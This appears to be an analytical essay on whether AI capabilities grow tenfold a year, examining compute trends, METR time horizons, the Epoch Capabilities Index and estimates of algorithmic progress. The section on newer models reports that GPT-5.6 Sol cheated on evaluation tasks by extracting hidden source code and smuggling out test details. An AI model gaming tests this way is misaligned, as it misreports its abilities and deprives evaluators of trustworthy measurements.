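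His third friction is competition for resources inside a company. Agents may get to run small optimisations costing less than $1 million a day, but people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly. It matters more to people who worry about losing control of AI, because a company is unlikely to let a model run experiments on that scale completely by itself.

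If progress were linear on a measure with a true zero, the tenfold claim could hold only briefly. A quantity that rises from 1 to 10 in a year and then adds 9 a year grows 1.9-fold in the second year and about 1.5-fold in the third. But Lambert doesn't say what he is measuring. Steady gains on a scale like the ECI are also linear, and they have coincided with exponential growth in time horizons. So he rejects the pace reading, can accept the input reading, and leaves room for the output reading on some measures.

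Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so METR's finding doesn't easily count against him. He compares progress to a series of S-shaped curves, each of which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Developers scaled up models in 2023, taught them to reason at length by 2025, and were now using AI to refine the whole process. He doubts that this refinement will produce the next big idea, such as a model that keeps learning while people use it.

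Dwarkesh Patel thinks big ideas may need less originality than this suggests. His example is the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already identified its central technique, attention, as a better way to carry information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If they are right, an agent that patiently combines known ideas and tests the results could make the next breakthrough.

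This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because we don't see the combinations that would have failed. But a lab with enough compute can try many combinations that fail. The best evidence against Lambert would be agents discovering something as important as reasoning models, with people doing little more than approving the budget. A second and third doubling of the pace would also be evidence against his view, because refining the existing process should produce a large gain that then tapers off.

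### Who decides what counts as better

Lambert's point about narrow research raises the question of who chooses the number that the agents improve. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A model that writes better code is only one part of the system that builds its successor. Something also has to supply the tasks, decide which results are good, and change tasks that stop being useful. People currently do much of this work.

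Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting abilities are real. But getting better at tasks that a program can grade doesn't show that a model is getting better at the other things it would need for exponential self-improvement.

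Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder on every pass but turns into a howl, because the sound system most strongly amplifies the frequencies that the room and equipment favour, and these soon drown out the speech. AI agents usually run as many copies of the same model, so they may also settle on similar tasks and ideas. Lambert has the same worry about agents working in parallel. Salvaggio thinks varied input could prevent this, and says that arranging it is difficult but not impossible.

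Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see the same weakness in how researchers test AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they say that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

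Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's models are narrow, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He replies that AI research is one of the fields where narrow ability is very useful. In mathematics, people care most about new concepts, and a proof is often valuable because it leads to them. An AI lab, by contrast, mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and it can find out by trying it.

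Patel's main example of a checkable measure is how well a model predicts text left out of its training data. He also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements found in one area often carry over to others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating images. Developers first tested reasoning methods on school mathematics and simple programming, and the methods are now useful much more widely.

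Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining such a measure is most of the work. Developers have to turn a vague goal into something a program can score, without letting the model score well by cheating. Patel replies that better data has driven much of the progress. In a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton University, he found that changes in data between 2019 and 2026 explained more of the improvement in early-stage training than changes in model design did. But the main advances in data were better filtering and better machine-generated text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so he expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.

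Patel seems right that gains on checkable measures often spread. His examples are less convincing on the point Wu and Salvaggio care about, because in each case people chose the measure, noticed the method was useful elsewhere and decided what to try next. He expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. Those models are about six years apart, so even that would be somewhat short of the pace reading.

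Salvaggio's objection doesn't strictly rule out any of the three readings. Developers can buy enough chips and find enough efficiencies to satisfy the input reading, and output can grow tenfold on tasks that a program can grade. Even the pace reading could come true if people kept supplying fresh goals and data. Salvaggio objects to the idea that the loop could run without those contributions from people, and therefore to self-sustaining acceleration. Refuting the objection would require an AI system to choose its own research goals and tests over several generations, and its successors to keep improving on varied tasks that people designed independently and kept hidden until the end.

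Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models. The "growing chasm" will have closed if expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' research and scores on open-ended work catch up with scores on checkable tasks.

### Better models in slow-moving institutions

Even if AI researchers overcome all these obstacles and models become far more capable within a year, Kapoor and colleagues would expect the effects on society to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations have to change first. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant. In their newer essay with Bommasani, they call AI potentially transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

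Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a drug took three years to discover and seven to test (invented figures), instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether better institutions, or more testing by computer simulation, could safely shorten the trials. They think many people instead treat the slow trials as a reason to dismiss AI's promise or to defend the existing rules.

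This argument contradicts the output reading if "useful work" means results that reach people, such as treatments that patients can get. It is compatible with tenfold growth in effective compute, the amount of code, or the number of candidate drugs. It also leaves the pace reading open for AI capabilities, because a lab could make ten years of progress in one year while hospitals changed very little.

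The best reply from believers in recursive self-improvement is that the feedback loop can work without any change in hospitals, as long as a few AI companies reorganise their own research. Those companies have the money, the expertise and a strong incentive to do it. Once much more capable AI exists, it could also help other organisations adapt. This reply only has to explain why AI labs might adopt AI much faster than the rest of the economy. It doesn't rely on the assumption, which Kapoor and colleagues criticise, that superintelligence would remove all obstacles.

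Rapid progress inside the labs therefore wouldn't refute Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions determine how quickly AI affects the world. The real test of that view is in fields with slow procedures and heavy regulation, such as medicine. If the number of new treatments reaching patients rose almost as fast as AI's measured abilities, without major reforms to trials or approval, the view would be wrong.

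## Which measured trends grow tenfold a year

Hardly any published AI trend grows exactly tenfold a year, but several come close. The computing power behind leading models grows three- to fivefold a year, and the price of a fixed result falls five- to tenfold. The time horizon has lately grown between sevenfold and seventeenfold a year, depending on the starting date. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, which corresponds to almost ninefold growth in effective compute.

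### Training compute and chips

The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to a 2024 estimate by Rahman and Owen, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Such details have become scarce for models released since 2024, and developers publish very little about the compute they use for post-training. The estimate therefore mostly describes models that are now at least two years old.

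The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year, or one doubling every seven months. Training runs can grow faster than this for a time by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. If a lab's own stock grows 3.3-fold a year and its largest run grows four- to fivefold, the share of its computing going to that run has to rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 every year. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Starting from 10%, the share would reach 100% in 5.5 to 12 years, and the share left for experiments would shrink each year.

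Neither training compute nor the stock of chips grows tenfold a year by itself. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows tenfold a year if efficiency rises 2- to 2.5-fold alongside training compute, or threefold alongside the stock of chips. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, with several around threefold. Tenfold growth in effective compute is therefore plausible, but it depends on efficiency growth, which is less certain than compute growth.

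### The price of a fixed result

Altman's claim that a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year is easier to check, because prices are public. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices for April 2024 to October 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by combining these prices with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on it. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

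They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + b\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right) + c\,t$$

where *s* is the model's score as a fraction and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *c* captures how the price changes when the score stays the same, so a fixed result gets cheaper by a factor of *e*⁻ᶜ each year. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the factor was between five and ten. It was smaller by almost half when they included all the other models.

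Earlier work found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year in the price per token. That price can be misleading for reasoning models, which write a lot before they answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, each answer costs half as much.

The rates behind the average also vary widely. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices, and their uncertainty range includes the possibility that prices did not fall. Altman's factor of ten is at the upper end of what they found. The total cost of running a benchmark has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

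Part of the price decline comes from cheaper hardware and from competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices near cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold a year. If the world's computing power grows as fast as its stock of chips, about 3.3-fold a year, it could run about ten times as many copies of a model of fixed ability each year (3 × 3.3). That is a tenfold trend, but it is well short of the 25-fold growth in copies that some arguments for an intelligence explosion use.

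### The time horizon

For most of 2025, METR's headline figure was a time horizon that doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger collection of tasks, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The long-run trend stayed the same but the recent one became steeper:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
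|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6× a year) | 196 days (3.6× a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6×) | 131 days (6.9×) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10×) | 89 days (17×) |

(A doubling time of 196 days is closer to six and a half months, which METR rounds up to seven. The new long-run figure still uses the old estimates for the earliest models.)

The popular claim that horizons grow tenfold a year comes from the middle of this range. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, gets a doubling time of 3.5 months by averaging four months and three, which are close to METR's fits from 2023 onwards and from 2024 onwards. A more recent fit, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from METR's data as of October 2026, gives 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The best estimate from this fit is sevenfold growth a year, with a range from 5 to 11 that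 includes tenfold.

Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. On the new collection, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These shifts make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and considers them better overall.

The long tasks are also the least certain part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so when a model can do nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of results. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. After correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR revised the estimate to 12.0 hours, with a 95% interval from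 about 5 to 61 hours.

### Higher reliability

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. In its formula, setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as *β*, the steepness of the curve, is the same for every model. In that case both grow at the same rate, and METR finds that the two trends are indeed very similar. But *β* does vary between individual models, as the figures that Metavert collected show:

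| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

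From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 50% but a longer one at 80%. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out in spring 2026 that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was on the existing trend or slightly below it, which weakened the case for reading its 50% result as a sign of acceleration, as some people had.

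Todd called the 80% horizon of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, a key thing to watch. He expected about 6 hours, based on Anthropic's own capability index, on which Mythos was ahead of trend. METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version (interval 1.6 to 6.7), still double the previous best. Mythos had 3.6 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 50% and 3.8 times at 80%, so the two measures had again grown by similar amounts. The gap between them for Opus 4.6 was probably mostly noise.

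The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for judging how much work a model can do unsupervised, though it still means one failure in five. It is also four to ten times shorter. Over the same year, the same model's 80% horizon can grow from 5 minutes to 50 while its 50% horizon grows from half an hour to 5 hours. Both grow tenfold, but they suggest very different amounts of work that people can hand over.

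### Newer models

Since then, cheating has made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its work would have to pass.

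| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.5 months, this one scoring decision changes the result as much as 16 months of progress would. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

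We can't determine from the result under the usual rule whether growth has slowed, either. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in late November 2025, seven months before the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling every 3.5 months would have raised the horizon to about 20 hours by the time of that test, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 10. The interval from 5 to 40 hours includes both.

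*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It argues that the recent gains came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which had previously used only a small part of developers' training compute. While that part is small, it can grow tenfold without adding much to the total. Once it is large, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. This seems sound for reinforcement learning, but another method could take its place, and the essay also allows for faster growth.

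Models normally write out their reasoning before answering. A related measure, their time horizon without this reasoning, rose very quickly later in 2026. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5. These horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and the paper's median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's newer model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, or 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's horizon.

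This is a jump by one model on one measure, and GPT-6 Astra did too well for the tests to estimate its performance precisely. Still, it shows that a steady seven-year trend can be a poor guide to the next model. It also makes a general slowdown in 2026 look less likely, although horizons with and without written reasoning don't necessarily grow together.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The record score on the public ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The highest score in Epoch AI's data is 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), which Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June 2026. That is 15 points above the record on 10 June 2025, which was 147.5.

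As of Epoch AI's 1 September data, no model had beaten Fable 5, and the trend line stood at about 165. This isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, because no model beat o1's December 2024 score until the end of March 2025 either, and the data leave out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The faster trend isn't just a result of where Epoch AI chose to divide the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for the others. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

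The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

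### What tenfold effective compute is worth on the ECI

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to compare the input reading with the index. From Epoch AI's data on models with known training compute, they take a gain of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

$$\Delta\text{ECI} = 6.5 \times \ln(\text{growth in effective compute})$$

For tenfold growth, this gives

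$$6.5 \times \ln 10 = 6.5 \times 2.303 \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

This is just above the trend of 14 points a year and equals the gain between June 2025 and June 2026. Conversely, a gain of 14 points a year implies that effective compute grows by a factor of *e*^(14/6.5), or about 8.6, each year. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which accounts for 9 to 10.5 of those points and leaves 3.5 to 5 for better algorithms.

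The conversion assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute, which would be true if each improvement helped small and large models by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In that case, doubling algorithmic efficiency could be worth more or less than the 4.5 points that the formula gives for doubling compute.

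The conversion also fits the earlier period poorly. Before reasoning models, the index rose 6 points a year, which corresponds to only 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute, but training compute alone should have grown four- to fivefold a year. Perhaps developers released few models much larger than GPT-4 in those years, or perhaps the index responds less to compute than the formula implies. Either way, the close match for the past year could be partly luck. It gives the input reading some support, but it isn't an independent measurement of effective compute.

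Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such comparisons. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, progress could be speeding up or slowing down even when the ECI rises in a straight line.

### Which readings the trends support

| Quantity | Period | Growth in a year | Newest figure | Main weakness |
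|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | since 2010 | 4–5× | few public figures after 2024 | newest models missing |
| World's stock of AI chips | recent years | 3.3× | 2026 estimate | only part of it trains models |
| Price of a fixed benchmark result | April 2024 to October 2025 | falls 5–10× | October 2025 | 1.7× to 31× depending on the score |
| 50% time horizon | since 2023 | 7× (range 5–11×) | about 17 hours, April 2026 | few long tasks, cheating |
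| ECI | since September 2024 | 14 points | 162.5, June 2026 | no meaningful ratios |

If "ten times better" means ten times the effective compute, the claim is probably about right. Training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold would multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, while an estimate based on the ECI is 8.6. The true figure could be well above or below ten, because nobody outside the labs has measured both factors for the newest models.

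The output reading holds on some measures. The time horizon has grown tenfold or more a year measured from 2024, and a little less measured from 2023. Revenue growth, which Todd likes because it is hard to game, has been rising toward that rate. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger part of the total, so the acceleration could fade now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

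None of the trends comes close if "ten times better" means that progress becomes ten times as fast. Progress on the ECI is about 2.3 times as fast as it was before reasoning models, and ten times that earlier pace would be 60 points a year. METR's steepest fit for the time horizon is 2.2 times as fast as its long-run trend, and ten times the long-run pace would mean a doubling every 20 days.

Tenfold yearly growth in inputs isn't by itself evidence of recursion, because developers can achieve it by buying chips and paying people to find better algorithms. Training compute was already growing four- to fivefold a year in the early 2010s, when no AI model could help with the research. The faster ECI trend also began too early for AI help to have started it, though AI help may be sustaining it now. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, judges from anecdotes that AI didn't speed up researchers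 at the labs until models like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models.

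## How fast training algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical compute, the other factor in effective compute. Researchers can't directly measure how good a lab's training methods are, so they infer it from the results and treat any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress.

### From two models to a yearly rate

Algorithmic progress is easiest to measure by comparing two models that perform equally well. Suppose one takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and another, released 18 months later, gets the same score with 10²⁴. The compute needed for that score has fallen tenfold in 1.5 years, so algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, per year.

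The newer model usually scores higher but also uses more compute, so researchers need to know how much of the gain the extra compute would have produced with the old methods. Suppose a lab's new model uses four times the compute of last year's and scores 18 points higher on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, then gaining 18 points with the old methods would take 10^(18/15), or about 16, times as much compute. The lab used only four times as much, so the remaining factor of four counts as algorithmic progress.

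In general, if the score rises by Δ points, a tenfold increase in compute is worth *k* points, and training compute grows by a factor *g*, then

$$\text{growth in algorithmic efficiency} = \frac{10^{\Delta/k}}{g}$$

The answer is very sensitive to *k*. The same two models would show twofold progress if *k* were 20, and almost eightfold if it were 12. To estimate *k*, researchers need several models of different sizes trained with the same methods, but few developers publish enough detail for that.

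In a February 2026 review of published estimates for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train: GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match its score. The difference implies that training algorithms became two to five times as efficient each year.

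The unexplained remainder also includes things that few people would call algorithms, such as better training data, errors in the compute estimates, and training aimed at the benchmark, so Ho prefers the term "software progress".

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The usual historical baseline comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3. With newer data, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 64,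 though the central estimate stays at about three.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reached a similar figure from time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to find out how much compute alone lengthens the horizon, and from this estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Ho classes the estimate as mostly about pretraining because data on post-training are scarce, though some people read it as covering all of training.

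Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied a much larger sample of 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separating methods that spread across the field from those particular to one developer. Shared methods cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods they compared are about 20 months apart, so the reduction was a little over threefold a year.

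The higher estimates mostly come from recent models and include more of what happens after pretraining. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the published range as 3- to 60-fold a year. The upper figure comes from a 2025 analysis by Scher, who tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of score levels. The average rate across levels is about 60-fold a year, but the median is only 16-fold. At one level the rate was 30,000-fold, which reflects the method more than progress in AI.

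| Estimate | Growth in a year | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–40× | mostly pretraining |
| Mertens and colleagues | just over 3× | – | methods shared across developers |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | mostly pretraining |
| Scher | 16× or 60× | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× | reaching a level others have already reached |
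| Ho's review | 10× | 2–50× | all training, including post-training |

Estimates vary widely with the method, even within one paper. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who devised the ECI, estimated a 6-fold improvement with their main approach, 20-fold with a different way of fitting the data, and 10-fold by directly comparing models with similar scores.

The threefold baseline is also questionable, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than they estimated. The agreement around three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but several methods with different flaws all suggest that pretraining efficiency improves severalfold a year.

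### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figure measures *catch-up* progress, or how quickly developers become able to reach an existing level of ability with less compute. It does not measure *frontier* progress, which is how much algorithmic improvements help the largest training runs produce abilities that no model has had before.

Catching up with the best models is easier than advancing beyond them. A developer already knows that the goal is achievable, and can often train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the stronger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, without which distillation would have been impossible.

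Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For catching up, they looked at the least compute needed to score 15% after adjusting for guesswork, a level models had already passed by January 2023. That compute fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Even if these declines took the full two and a half years covered by the data, they average almost fivefold and 36-fold a year.

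At the frontier, by contrast, they found that compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the leading models, and that the increase in compute was enough to explain the whole improvement between them. The best model in their last period, GPT-4.5, used roughly 5,000 times the training compute of the best in their first, a version of Meta's Llama. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so this number is an estimate.

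Catch-up rates are also prone to error because they follow record holders. If someone underestimates the compute used to train one small model, that model sets the record and makes progress look faster. Models also differ for reasons unrelated to time. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for the developer and the release period.

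The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model, and it helps explain why prices fall so quickly. The frontier rate matters more for judging the claim that the best models will keep getting ten times better every year.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the historical trend. They started from the total efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reported for 2012 to 2023, which was 22,000-fold, and checked how much of it they could reproduce. (Hans Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*.)

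The researchers began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same error. On a small transformer, they varied components such as the way the model represents word order and the rule that updates its parameters during training. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the common schedules for adjusting how fast the model learns made almost no difference.

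The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from the switch to transformers, they would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't include, such as better data, raise the total to about 76-fold. The historical estimate is still about 290 times larger.

Scale could explain most of this gap. Before transformers, many language models were *LSTMs*, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower error it needed 29 times as much. With *C* for training compute, the error above an unavoidable minimum shrank roughly as

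$$C^{-0.093}\ \text{(transformer)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^{-0.067}\ \text{(LSTM)}$$

The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as representative of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
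|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

(The better balance is the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained them on, a mistake that costs more as training runs grow.)

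The total is 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate and works out to 2.1-fold a year. More importantly, the two largest gains depend on scale. If a lab had switched to transformers in 2018 and then kept buying chips without changing its algorithms, its methods would still have seemed to improve every year compared with LSTMs.

The measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever-larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size.

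The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total can be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, or 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year, even when the curves still match the small-scale experiments. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in these variations, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. The experiments left out post-training, so the conclusion doesn't extend to it.

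### How much of the progress is data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data either. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now use heavily filtered text and text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which shows that they value it but not how much compute it saves.

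Patel and Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a publicly known model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap here too.

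This supports Millidge for small models, but the balance could be different at the frontier. A small model has little room to store its training data, so it benefits greatly from careful filtering. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and may do better with more of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research suggesting that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Patel and Han also point out that many design improvements keep very large training runs from failing rather than saving operations. This matters a lot to a leading lab but barely shows up in small experiments.

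Filtering also has a limit, because most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web crawl. Further progress will have to come from new sources, such as human experts or text written by models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this limit would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a useful breakdown of the gains, though Steven Byrnes, who wrote it, says he has no experience of training language models. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately, along with methods that let models handle long texts, whose value he can't quantify. Fitting software to particular chips can also save a lot, but he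 thinks the savings always reach a limit, because a chip can't be more than fully used.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of the higher estimates count some engineering work twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because of problems connecting them. If engineers then get it back to 60%, someone could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that gain.

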